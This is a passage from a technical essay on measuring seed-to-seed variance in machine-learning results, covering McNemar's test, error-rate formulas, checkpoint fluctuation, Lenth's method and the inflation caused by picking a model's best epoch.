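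The set-up partly explains this contrast. Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which forced the accuracies to be close. They also verified only 100 inputs per network, but the resulting sampling error explains at most about 5 of the 28.9 points. The size of the permitted pixel change probably matters more. Average certified robustness fell from 82% to 22% as that size rose from 0.006 to 0.008. The 28.9 points were measured in the middle of this drop, where small differences between networks produce large differences in score.

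More training data usually makes results steadier, but Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, found methods whose variance spikes at particular training-set sizes. They trained models to predict a number together with its uncertainty, and repeated each experiment 50 times at sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples. On robot-arm data, the variance of two methods peaked at 500 examples. At the worst size on a bicycle-hire dataset, only 5.9% of single runs came within 10% of the average score.

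Each of these runs drew new training data as well as a new seed, so the spikes don't come from seed variance alone. The scores also measure predicted probabilities, not classification accuracy. Changing the training objective made the spikes much smaller, which suggests that they depend on the method. Still, a σ measured with one amount of training data may not hold for another.

### How much comes from the data

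Bouthillier and colleagues compared sources of variance on five tasks, with 200 runs for each source, and found that resampling the data moved scores most. The order of the training examples and the initial weights mattered about equally. Each generally contributed less than half the variance of resampling, which still allows a standard deviation up to 71% as large. They also repeated hyperparameter searches 20 times, with 200 trials in each. The choice of hyperparameters added about as much variance as the initial weights, so a high score can come from a lucky search as well as a lucky seed.

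Their figure for variation from resampling the data should not be added to σ when comparing A and B on one validation set. Each resampling changed both the training and the scoring examples, and much of the resulting spread was item noise, which A and B partly share.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same overlap between sources of variance that Summers and Dinneen found, in a 300-million-parameter language model. The model's final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did, compared with the 0.0105 expected if the two sources contributed independently.

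### Whether a lucky seed gives a better model

Picard noticed that the spread between his CIFAR-10 runs stopped shrinking once accuracy had levelled off, and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. If so, a developer could get a better model by training many times and keeping the best run.

Jordan tested whether some runs had produced better networks by splitting the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two halves. If they had, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. After 64 epochs of training, the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 pp above average on the second, although they must have been about 0.25 pp above average on the first. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

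The reason is that the networks make nearly independent errors. In Jordan's example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% did so for another. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Each run gets different borderline images right. A run with an unusually high score got more of them right by chance, and that advantage doesn't carry over to new images.

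Jordan used the small departures from independence to estimate how much underlying accuracy varies from seed to seed, and found a standard deviation of 0.033 pp for the 64-epoch CIFAR-10 recipe and 0.034 pp for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, this is less than a quarter of the spread on the test set. The rest is finite-sample noise, most of which a larger evaluation set would remove. With 40,000 images instead of 10,000, the test-set standard deviation would fall from 0.15 to about 0.08 pp, and a gap of 0.4 pp would be clearly significant.

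Even with this result, Picard is right to worry that a published lead on a fixed test set could be luck. Computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and researchers try many small changes to their models before submitting. Picard argues that this amounts to an unintended search for lucky seeds, from which reviewers tend to pick the highest scores. Jordan addresses a different question, whether the lucky model is better on new images. After standard training it is not, so a lead that came from a lucky seed will mostly disappear on new data.

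Jordan suggests that if all seeds give equally good models, practitioners can confidently train once per configuration. This is good advice for someone who needs one working classifier, and the developer has no reason to retrain B in search of a better seed. But training each recipe once doesn't establish which is better, because a comparison on 10,000 images is still subject to the full seed-to-seed σ of 0.15 pp.

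With some training recipes, some seeds do produce better models than others. Networks trained for only 4 epochs on CIFAR-10 had an underlying standard deviation of 0.52 pp, and those that did well on one half of the test set tended to do well on the other. The underlying standard deviation was 2.08 pp for BERT-large, compared with 0.21 pp for BERT-base. Fine-tuning BERT-large several times and keeping the best model on a validation set can therefore bring a real improvement. For BERT-base, the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 pp above average on the test set.

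Seeds also matter more when the test images differ in kind from the training images. Jordan evaluated his 1,000 ImageNet networks on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and estimated an underlying standard deviation of 0.257 pp. With that much variation, 50 runs will typically include two whose accuracies on such drawings differ by more than 1 pp.

Results vary for measures other than ordinary accuracy. Le and Cao repeated the split-half experiment for certified robustness. The correlation between halves was at least 0.966 on handwritten digits, so seeds that scored well on one half also tended to score well on the other, but it was as low as 0.311 on pictures of the surface of Mars. For image generators, *The FID Lottery* reports that retraining moved the quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from one trained model. Generating more images for the evaluation does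 not reduce the variation from retraining.

### Choosing a comparable case

A borrowed σ should come from a recipe with similar data, architecture and training length, and from an evaluation set of known size. Similar accuracy is not enough, because the variance can still differ. Jordan lowered his CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 87.5% in two separate ways, by removing 80% of the training data and by removing data augmentation. The network trained without augmentation had 3.5 times the variance of the one trained on less data.

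The size of the evaluation set can make one recipe look steadier than another. Jordan's ImageNet classifier had a σ of 0.12 pp, which is below the break-even value for A and B, but he measured it on 50,000 images. On 10,000 images it would have been about 0.25 pp, because nearly all of the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of images. The spread also depends on the benchmark. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of a single run. HellaSwag scores varied much less.

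It is unsafe to borrow a σ from a small evaluation set, or to draw conclusions from one. The models in *SD-Search* varied about three times as much on 125 questions as on sets of more than 3,000. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), scores on small mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds that controlled only how a finished model sampled its answers, so these figures don't measure training variance. A reader who borrows a σ has to check which kind of seed was varied.

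When scores are close to zero, a standard deviation of even a point can be a substantial fraction of the mean. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports standard deviations averaging 28% of the mean score for object detectors trained on a handful of examples. On aerial photographs of airports, the three scores were 7.98, 6.45 and 8.10 out of 100. Their standard deviation was 0.92 points, about 12% of the mean of 7.5.

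With short training or unstable fine-tuning, small changes to the recipe can change σ a lot, so a σ measured on a similar recipe is a weak guide. Too high a learning rate has a similar effect, even in long training. When Jordan doubled his best learning rate, the underlying variance rose fivefold, although σ rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 pp. If A and B were trained in any of these ways, the developer should treat a published σ as a rough minimum and expect the occasional failed run.

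Seed variance is even harder to estimate under distribution shift, because a σ measured on one shifted test set doesn't apply to another. Across Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet networks, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was essentially unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, whose photographs also differ from the training images. Someone who plans to use a classifier on a new kind of image needs to score repeated runs on that kind of image.

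## Estimating seed variance from the runs at hand

A σ borrowed from someone else's recipe may not fit, but the developer of A and B can get some information about σ without retraining. The sources are the two models' predictions on the validation images, the 100 validation scores from each run, and any older single runs of related recipes. Each way of estimating σ from them rests on an assumption that may be wrong. The estimates can be compared with the break-even standard deviation of 0.14 pp.

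### Counting the images on which A and B differ

The most useful record is which images each model got right. If nobody saved the predictions, running both models on the validation set once more recovers them. Suppose the counts are:

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 9,230 | 210 |
| A wrong | 250 | 310 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 460 discordant images. Write b for the number that only B gets right (250) and c for the number that only A gets right (210). Then

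> z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For A and B, z is 40/√460 = 1.87, with a p-value of about 0.06. Stata's *approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) uses z², so the threshold for significance is 3.84 instead of 1.96. Dietterich subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, because counts are whole numbers and the normal curve is continuous. With this many images the correction makes little difference, lowering z to 1.82 and raising the p-value to 0.07.

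If A and B were equally accurate on images of this kind, each discordant image would be equally likely to favour either model. The test therefore computes the probability that 460 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 250 to 210.

Given the two accuracies, the number of discordant images could be anywhere from 40 (if B is right wherever A is) to 1,080 (if the models share no mistakes). Over that range, z falls from 6.3 to 1.2. The gap of 40 images is significant at the 5% level if at most 416 images are discordant.

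### Why the count includes some seed variance

McNemar's test uses the number of discordant images, which depends partly on the seeds. Dietterich warns that the test does not directly measure the randomness of training, and that people should use it only if they believe this randomness is small, which seems to rule it out for comparing recipes. A short derivation from Jordan's definitions shows how much of the seed variance the number of discordant images does capture.

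Imagine training each recipe many times. Let εi be the share of recipe A's runs that get image i wrong, and ηi the share of recipe B's. One run of A and one independent run of B are discordant on image i with probability

> εi(1 − ηi) + ηi(1 − εi) = εi(1 − εi) + ηi(1 − ηi) + (εi − ηi)²

Adding this up over all n images and dividing by n² gives

> expected value of (b + c)/n² = Σ [ εi(1 − εi) + ηi(1 − ηi) + (εi − ηi)² ] / n²

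The left-hand side is the squared standard error that McNemar's test uses for the gap. On the right, Σ εi(1 − εi)/n² is Jordan's formula for the variance of a recipe's accuracy across seeds when errors on different images are independent. Each image then behaves like a separate biased coin with variance εi(1 − εi), and these variances add. The terms in ηi are the corresponding variance for recipe B.

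The remaining part, Σ (εi − ηi)²/n², is item noise. Some images suit recipe A and others suit recipe B, and a fresh sample of images would contain a different mix. (This part also includes a contribution from the true average difference between the recipes, but it is negligible for gaps of this size.)

If errors are independent, the standard error covers both models' seed variance and the item noise. McNemar's test can then show whether one recipe is better than the other on new images, even though each was trained only once. This works because, although one pair of runs gives only one outcome per image, the validation set has thousands of images, and many are borderline ones that can go either way when a recipe is retrained.

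The count also gives a rough upper estimate of σ. Assuming the recipes have the same seed variance, σ would be √(460/2)/10,000, or 0.152 pp, if the (εi − ηi)² part were zero. Any real difference in which images the recipes' models tend to misclassify would make σ smaller. The estimate is slightly above the break-even value because the gap is slightly short of significance.

Jordan's formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 pp for his 64-epoch CIFAR-10 recipe, which had nearly the same accuracy as A. Two runs of that recipe would therefore be discordant on about 420 images. If A and B resemble that recipe, most of their 460 discordant images would have appeared even if the developer had trained A twice.

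A developer who has an old second run of recipe A can get a better estimate of σ. The two runs have the same εi, so the item-noise part vanishes and √((b + c)/2)/n estimates σ directly. If the runs are discordant on 420 images, σ is about 0.145 pp, with a margin of error of only a few per cent if errors are independent. Estimating σ from the two runs' accuracies would be very imprecise, because they provide only one squared difference.

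### What McNemar's test leaves out

McNemar's standard error assumes that a network's errors on different images are independent. Jordan proves that the underlying seed variance equals the average covariance between a network's errors on two randomly drawn images. If that covariance is positive, errors tend to occur together and the standard error is too small.

To estimate the omitted part, Jordan subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce from the variance he observed across runs:

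> underlying seed variance = n/(n − 1) × ( observed variance − Σ εi(1 − εi)/n² )

He used this method to estimate an underlying standard deviation of 0.033 pp for the 64-epoch recipe. Only five pairs of test images, out of about 50 million, departed from independence by more than 2%. After 4 epochs of training, assuming independent errors gave a predicted standard deviation of only 0.22 pp, while the observed value was 0.56 pp. This calculation requires many runs of one recipe, because a single run gives only one outcome for each pair of images, which isn't enough to tell whether the errors are correlated.

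The consequences depend on the size of the underlying variance. Suppose recipes A and B are equally good on average and their runs are typically discordant on 460 of 10,000 images. McNemar's test should then give a false positive 5% of the time. The actual rates are:

| Underlying seed standard deviation of each recipe (pp) | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
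| 0.2 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 57% |

With long, standard training, omitting seed variance barely matters. Adding twice the square of 0.033 pp to the squared standard error lowers z for A and B from 1.87 to 1.82. With short training or unstable fine-tuning, a significant result could easily be due to the seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give an example of mistakes that come in groups. Changing only the seed lowered one of their Greek reasoning models' accuracy on "true" statements from 84.7% to 17.3%. With the new seed, the model answered "unknown" instead, while its results on the other two kinds of statement did not change. McNemar's test would count each changed answer as separate evidence, although they all changed for one reason.

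Of three runs of the same recipe, the two most different scored 76.4 and 68.7 on 1,000 questions. These scores are averages over three subject areas, but if they were simple accuracies, one run could be right and the other wrong on at most 549 questions. In that case z would be at least 3.2, and the test would find a significant difference between two runs of the same recipe.

In Dietterich's experiments, the false-positive rate of McNemar's test never exceeded its target, and he recommended the test for algorithms that "can be executed only once". Those experiments offer little reassurance here. In his simulations, he drew each error independently, so the test was bound to do well, but he acknowledged that real errors on similar examples tend to be correlated. He also used two real learning algorithms, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which he adjusted until their average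 accuracies matched. Those test sets had at most a few hundred examples, so item noise was large enough to hide a good deal of training variance.

A larger evaluation set makes the problem worse, because it shrinks McNemar's standard error but not the underlying seed variance. If 10% of 300 test examples are discordant, an underlying standard deviation of 0.5 pp raises the false-positive rate to only about 7%. In the table above, the same standard deviation gives a rate of 57%. With 100,000 images and the same share of discordant images as for A and B, even 0.033 pp would roughly double the rate, to 11%.

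Nor does the test correct for choosing each model's best epoch on these same images.

### Formulas that need only the error rate

A reader of a paper usually can't rerun its two models and has only their accuracies and the size of the evaluation set. Jordan shows that these can be enough to predict σ if the training recipe has class-wise calibration. This means that the share of runs that give an image a certain label matches how often that label is right. For example, among the images that 30–40% of runs label "cat", 30–40% are cats.

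With two classes, calibration fixes the variance exactly. Take the images that 70% of runs call positive. If 70% of them really are positive, the other 30% of runs are wrong about those. On the images that are really negative, 70% of runs are wrong. The average error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Each image's variance across runs is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whatever its true label, which is half of the error rate. The same ratio holds for any share of runs, so when the underlying seed variance is negligible,

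> σ² ≈ err / (2n)

where err is the recipe's error rate. Jordan tested this on 511 two-class tasks, which he made by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The formula accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.996). Its squared errors were 70 times smaller on average than those of the binomial formula.

With k classes, we know only that σ² is at least err/(nk). The variance would equal this bound if the networks split evenly among all k labels on every image where their predictions differed. That seems unlikely for a good classifier, which probably confuses cats with dogs far more often than with lorries.

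If errors on different images are independent, the binomial formula gives an upper limit on the seed-to-seed variance. The variance of the error count is then the sum of εi(1 − εi), where εi is the probability that a run misclassifies image i. For a given average error rate, this sum is largest when every image is equally hard. In practice, most images are easy for nearly every run and a few are hard for nearly every run, so both kinds contribute little variance.

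If A's images belong to ten classes, the limits are

> √(0.056 / (10,000 × 10)) = 0.075 pp and √(0.056 × 0.944 / 10,000) = 0.23 pp

The gap of 0.4 pp is 3.8 standard errors at the lower limit and 1.2 at the upper limit, so we can't tell from the limits whether it is significant. Between models like these, a gap above about 0.64 pp would be significant even at the upper limit, and one below about 0.21 pp would not be significant even at the lower limit.

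The two-class formula is a reasonable guess within that range, even for ten classes. It gives 0.167 pp for A. It also gives 0.167 pp for Jordan's 64-epoch recipe, where the measured value is 0.149 pp, and 0.22 pp for the 90%-accurate network that Summers and Dinneen retrained, where the measured value is 0.26 pp. On this evidence, σ for A and B is more likely above the break-even value than below it.

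### When the binomial formula is too high, and when it is too low

Knopov and Shvai compared the binomial formula with the observed spread in two public collections of repeatedly trained models. One contains 1,000 runs of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. The other contains 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT, which its creators fine-tuned on SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) and on MNLI and RTE (both about whether one sentence follows from another).

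The table below converts their figures to standard deviations. The column for independent errors uses the binomial variance multiplied by one minus the correlation between runs. This correlation measures how strongly the runs agreed on which examples were right.

| Task | Runs | Examples | Mean accuracy | Binomial (pp) | Independent errors (pp) | Observed σ (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
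| SST-2 | 25 | 872 | 92.0% | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MNLI | 25 | 9,815 | 84.3% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RTE | 25 | 277 | 62.8% | 2.9 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 1,000 | 10,000 | 48.7% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.36 |

The binomial variance was 3.6 times the observed variance on SST-2 and 2.9 times on MNLI. All 25 models were right on the same 82% of SST-2 examples, so those examples added nothing to the differences between runs. Assuming independent errors predicts the observed spread almost exactly on both tasks, which suggests that Jordan's finding extends to some fine-tuned language models.

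On RTE and the small CIFAR-10 network, the observed σ was two to three times the binomial value, so the binomial value was not an upper limit. Fine-tuning on RTE is unstable, and a minority of the CIFAR-10 seeds produced much worse networks, with the lowest tenth at least 2 pp below the median and the worst 8 pp below it. The BERT-large models that Jordan fine-tuned also exceeded the binomial value. Their σ was 2.24 pp, while the binomial value for 1,725 examples is at most 1.2 pp at any accuracy.

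The calibration formulas can also overestimate σ. For SST-2, which has two classes, err/(2n) gives 0.68 pp, but the observed value is 0.49 pp. For MNLI, which has three, the supposed minimum is 0.23 pp, slightly above the observed 0.21 pp. Twenty-five runs don't determine σ precisely, but the strong agreement between runs also suggests that these models are not calibrated in the required sense. They tend to make the same mistakes, probably because they were fine-tuned on the same data and had learned similar things about the language beforehand.

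Class-wise calibration also implies that two runs of one recipe give different labels on about as many examples as each gets wrong, a result that Jordan credits to Jiang and colleagues (2021). His own 64-epoch networks came close, with 5.19% disagreement and 5.58% errors. Anyone who has predictions from two runs can easily compare these rates. If the disagreement is much lower than the error rate, the calibration formulas will probably overestimate σ.

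### Fluctuation over the last checkpoints

Validation accuracy usually fluctuates from epoch to epoch, even late in training. The standard deviation of the last 20 scores measures this fluctuation within one run, so it may be a poor estimate of σ, the standard deviation across seeds. Developers may be tempted to use it because nearly all of them already have those scores.

The best evidence that seed variance can be estimated from the runs at hand comes from Heineman and colleagues. They trained 20 language models with about a billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and scored every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) on several benchmarks. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more over the final checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Because repeating large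 runs is expensive, they used checkpoint fluctuation as their measure of noise.

The correlation across benchmarks between checkpoint fluctuation and seed standard deviation (σ) shows which benchmarks are noisy, but not how large σ is. If σ were three times the checkpoint fluctuation on every benchmark, R² would be 1, but using the fluctuation as σ would give an estimate three times too small. Some correlation is expected anyway, because a small benchmark of borderline questions gives unsteady scores both between checkpoints and between seeds. The developer has one validation set and needs σ for one recipe, which the correlation doesn't provide.

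Heineman and colleagues also averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints before comparing runs, which removes much of the noise in a single final score. They then divided all their standard deviations by the mean score. Their R² therefore doesn't describe how well fluctuation predicts σ, the spread of single final scores in percentage points.

The fluctuation between checkpoints also depends on the learning rate. Many recipes, including Jordan's CIFAR-10 recipes, lower the learning rate towards zero by the end of training. The weights then hardly move, so the last few checkpoints are nearly the same network and get nearly the same score, even though a different seed would have led to a different network. If the learning rate is zero, the fluctuation is zero but σ is unchanged.

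Suppose A's last 20 scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 pp. This is below the calibration formula's minimum of 0.075 pp, so it more likely reflects a low learning rate than low seed-to-seed variance. Using it as σ anyway would put the gap between A and B at 5.7 standard errors.

Epoch-to-epoch fluctuation in accuracy is more informative when it is large. If accuracy has levelled off while the learning rate is still high, a run's score at any epoch is its average level plus a fluctuation. The variance between seeds at that epoch is the variance of the average levels plus the variance of the fluctuations, so σ should be at least as large as the typical fluctuation. If late scores vary by 0.2 pp from epoch to epoch, a 0.4 pp lead at any one epoch is weak evidence. A smaller fluctuation of 0.05 pp doesn't make that lead convincing, because the average level may still vary widely between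 seeds.

Any steady rise in accuracy will count as noise unless it is removed first, for instance by fitting a line and measuring the scatter around it. Heineman and colleagues found that 20 checkpoints were usually enough to get within 20% of the fluctuation they measured over 30. But they drew the 20 from those same 30, which makes the agreement look better than it is. Twenty independent scores would be that close to the true value only about 78% of the time, and neighbouring checkpoints are not independent.

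### The spread of many single-run comparisons

Developers often try many changes to a recipe and train each variant once. If most of the changes have no real effect, most of the differences between the variants are noise, and their typical size gives an estimate of σ.

In 1989, the statistician Russell Lenth proposed a way to estimate the standard error of an effect in experiments without repeats. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the effects plots in Analyze Factorial Design* describes the procedure. The analyst takes the absolute values of the measured effects and multiplies their median by 1.5. Any effect with an absolute value more than 2.5 times this result is probably real, so the analyst discards it. Multiplying the median of the remaining absolute values by 1.5 gives the estimated standard error of one effect. The factor is 1.5 because, for a normal distribution centred on zero,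 the median distance from zero is about two-thirds of the standard deviation.

Because Lenth's method uses medians, a few large, real improvements won't distort its estimate, but many small ones will. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) measured this distortion by first using Lenth's method and then repeating the runs.

The experiment tested five changes to a language model with 51 million active parameters: expert layers (where each input uses only part of the network), a different optimiser, a partial replacement for attention, extra normalisation and an attention gate. It covered 16 of the 32 possible combinations, balanced so that each effect could be calculated as the average of eight runs minus the average of the other eight. This gave 15 effects, five for the individual changes and ten for pairs of changes that might help or hinder each other. Each effect was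 measured on the model's loss on held-out text, in nats, where lower is better.

With one seed, the median size of the 15 effects was 0.0094 nats. Lenth's procedure gives a cut-off of 0.035, which removes the three largest effects. The median of the other 12 is 0.0068, so the estimated standard error of an effect is 0.0102 nats. An effect that compares two averages of eight runs has half the standard deviation of a single run, so the implied standard deviation between runs is about 0.020 nats.

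Sengupta then trained all 16 combinations with a second seed and one of them with three more. The repeated runs gave a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats, about a sixth of Lenth's estimate. Ten of the 15 average effects were larger than the margin of error based on the repeats, so the assumption that most effects are inactive was false. Lenth's method had counted real effects as noise, which inflated its estimate so much that only the three largest effects could be distinguished from noise. The repeats also confirmed the benefit of extra normalisation and several interactions.

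Sengupta points out that the repeated-run estimate also has a weakness. All combinations with the same seed were trained on the same data in the same order, so their errors may be correlated. This correlation could account for part of the sixfold difference, but probably not most of it, because the effects were very similar with both seeds.

The developer of A and B can adapt this method if they have several variants of the recipe, but shouldn't measure them all against A. JMP's *Statistical Details for Lenth's Pseudo-Standard Error* (2026) requires the comparisons to be independent and have the same variance. Comparisons with A would all share its seed noise, so if A's run was unlucky, every variant would appear to be an improvement. It is safer to measure each variant's distance from the median score of all the variants. If the median distance is 12 images, for example, the first estimate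 of σ is 18 images, or 0.18 pp, before any outliers are discarded.

The estimate is also imprecise when there are few variants. Minitab allows for this by treating 15 effects as only five degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier for a 95% margin from 1.96 to 2.57. The best variants are those that nobody expected to matter much, such as a slightly different weight decay, because the spread among large architecture changes would mostly reflect real differences.

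This method tends to overestimate seed variance, but unlike McNemar's test and the error-rate formulas, it does include that variance, because each variant is a separate run. If one in four variants of an ordinary recipe scores several points below the rest, the training itself may be unstable.

### Which estimate to use

For long, standard training, anyone who has both models should run McNemar's test on their per-image predictions. If a second run of either recipe already exists, it gives a better estimate of σ than comparing A with B does. A similar recipe that someone has run many times can provide an allowance for underlying seed variance.

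For short training or fine-tuning that might be unstable, the spread of past variants is a better guide than McNemar's test, which could be badly wrong. A reader who has only published accuracies can use the error-rate formulas, but these give a clear answer only when the gap is large or very small. Checkpoint fluctuation is the last choice and should be used only to cast doubt on a gap.

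## Correcting for the choice of the best epoch

The scores of 94.4% and 94.8% are best-epoch accuracies, each the highest of 100 validation scores from one run. The estimates so far don't account for this. If a model's accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, its highest score probably comes from an epoch that happened to suit these 10,000 images. Selection inflation is how much a score is too high because it was chosen as the best of several noisy scores on the same data.

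### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose two epochs have the same underlying accuracy, and chance independently moves each score up or down by 20 images with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the higher of the two is 20 images too high in three cases out of four, and 20 too low only when both epochs were unlucky. On average, the higher score is therefore 10 images too high. This inflation grows with more epochs, because it is less likely that all of them were unlucky.

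For K independent scores with the same true level and normally distributed noise, the highest score lies on average m standard deviations above that level, where

> m = K × ∫ x Φ(x)^(K − 1) φ(x) dx

The formula is a special case of one in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x)^(K − 1) is the chance that the other K − 1 scores are all below x. The formula includes the factor K because any of the K scores could be the highest.

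| Independent scores (K) | m | Inflation if noise is 0.05 pp | 0.10 pp | 0.20 pp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.03 pp | 0.06 pp | 0.11 pp |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.06 pp | 0.12 pp | 0.23 pp |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.08 pp | 0.15 pp | 0.31 pp |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.10 pp | 0.20 pp | 0.41 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.13 pp | 0.25 pp | 0.50 pp |

The noise in the scores usually affects the inflation more than the number of scores does. Doubling the noise doubles the inflation, but going from 10 scores to 100 raises it by only about 60%.

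### Which epochs count

A run of 100 epochs rarely provides 100 independent chances of a lucky score. The early epochs don't count because the model is still learning. In Picard's longer CIFAR-10 runs, average accuracy stopped rising after about epoch 25, so only the epochs on that plateau had a real chance of producing the highest score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 pp, an epoch whose underlying accuracy is 0.5 pp below the plateau would need noise to raise its score by five standard deviations to match the plateau's average.

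*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) derives a similar result for several models scored on a growing number of shared examples. The bias grows while the models' scores are close and becomes negligible once one model has a clear lead.

Epochs on the plateau are not independent either. The network at epoch 81 is the network at epoch 80 after one more pass through the data, and late in training it gets mostly the same images right. Scores that are high by luck therefore tend to occur in neighbouring epochs. If high and low spells last about five epochs and the plateau lasts 50, the run has roughly 10 effective draws. This crude count is good enough, because using 5 or 20 draws instead of 10 would change m by less than 0.4.

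The developer can get both numbers from the validation curve. The epoch noise is the standard deviation of the plateau scores after removing any steady rise. This standard deviation doesn't include luck that all epochs of a run share, such as an unusually easy set of images. Shared luck doesn't add to selection inflation either, because it raises every epoch's score equally and doesn't change which is highest.

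### When the inflation cancels and when it creates a gap

Both scores in a comparison are usually best-epoch accuracies, so what matters is the difference between their inflations:

> extra gap = (m for B × epoch noise of B) − (m for A × epoch noise of A)

If the two models have the same noise and the same number of effective draws, the inflations cancel on average and the gap needs no correction. Otherwise, choosing the best epoch can create a gap between two equally good recipes:

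| How the recipes differ | A | B | Gap from selection alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B trains for longer | 10 draws, noise 0.20 pp | 30 draws, noise 0.20 pp | 0.10 pp |
| B's scores are noisier | 10 draws, noise 0.10 pp | 10 draws, noise 0.20 pp | 0.15 pp |
| Only A's learning rate decays | 2 draws, noise 0.05 pp | 10 draws, noise 0.20 pp | 0.28 pp |
| The developer scores A only at the end | 1 draw, noise 0.20 pp | 10 draws, noise 0.20 pp | 0.31 pp |

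The learning-rate schedule affects both the number of effective draws and the amount of noise. If the rate decays to nearly zero, both are small, while a constant rate keeps the scores fluctuating. A model scored several times per epoch also gets more draws than one scored once per epoch.

Suppose A and B have 10 effective draws each, with an epoch noise of 0.10 pp for A and 0.20 pp for B. The inflation is then about 0.15 pp for A and 0.31 pp for B. Subtracting it leaves plateau accuracies of about 94.25% and 94.49%, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 pp to about 0.25 pp. With 5 draws each, the gap would be 0.28 pp, and with 30 draws each, 0.20 pp. With 10 draws each but the noise levels swapped, the gap would grow to 0.55 pp.

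Seed noise could explain a gap of 0.25 pp much more easily than the original gap. The break-even standard deviation falls from 0.14 pp to 0.09 pp. With the σ of 0.149 pp that Jordan measured for a similar recipe, two equally good recipes would differ by at least 0.25 pp about a quarter of the time, and by at least the original gap 6% of the time. Using 25 images instead of 40 in McNemar's formula, with the same 460 discordant images, lowers z from 1.87 to about 1.2.

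Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) report a gap that shrank like this in *Where the Numbers Come From*. They compared two programs that detect intrusions from records of a computer's activity, scoring how well each ranks attacks on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained 40 models of each program and evaluated each model at seven points during training. Picking every model's best epoch on the test data gave averages of 0.526 and 0.334, a gap of 0.19. At the final epoch, the averages were 0.280 and 0.179, a gap of 0.10. On a second dataset, where the other program was ahead, the gap shrank from 0.19 to 0.15. On each dataset, the same program led under both rules, so someone who looked only at the ranking would not have noticed the inflation.

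### How much of the gain survives on other examples

So far the calculation has treated all epoch noise as luck. Some of it may be real, because underlying accuracy can also change from one epoch to the next. Suppose that it varies over the plateau with standard deviation ω, and that luck on the validation images adds independent noise with standard deviation ν. If both are normally distributed, the share of the best epoch's lead that carries over to new images is, on average,

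> ω² / (ω² + ν²)

If half the variance in B's scores came from real differences between checkpoints, B's best checkpoint would be about 0.15 pp better than B's plateau average, and only the other 0.15 pp would be inflation. The real gain would matter to someone about to ship this checkpoint. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on other examples can separate ω from ν, which a single validation curve can't do.

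Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did this for language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics and commonsense questions in 75 runs and saved 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints from each run. They then randomly split the evaluation questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 splits, using each half in turn to choose the checkpoint.

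On the half of the questions used to choose the best checkpoint, that checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 pp on average. On the other half, its average lead was 0.05 pp, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.34. Almost all of the 1.33 pp advantage was therefore luck on the questions used to make the choice.

When the best checkpoint was chosen and scored on the full evaluation set, it led by 0.97 pp, which also fits this explanation. If the lead came entirely from having a finite number of questions, doubling that number would divide the lead by √2, from 1.33 to 0.94 pp. A mostly real lead would have stayed near 1.33 pp.

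Chang and colleagues also tested whether more validation data helps. This time they chose checkpoints using validation examples and scored them on separate test questions.

| Task | Runs | Validation examples | Gain from the larger set | Lead over the final checkpoint with the larger set (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 60 | 32, then 305–313 | 0.32 pp | 0.01 pp (−0.33 to 0.35) |
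| Commonsense | 12 | 32, then 1,024 | 0.87 pp | 0.09 pp (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| School mathematics, new validation questions | 12 | 32, then 1,024 | 0.40 pp | 0.35 pp (−0.36 to 1.34) |

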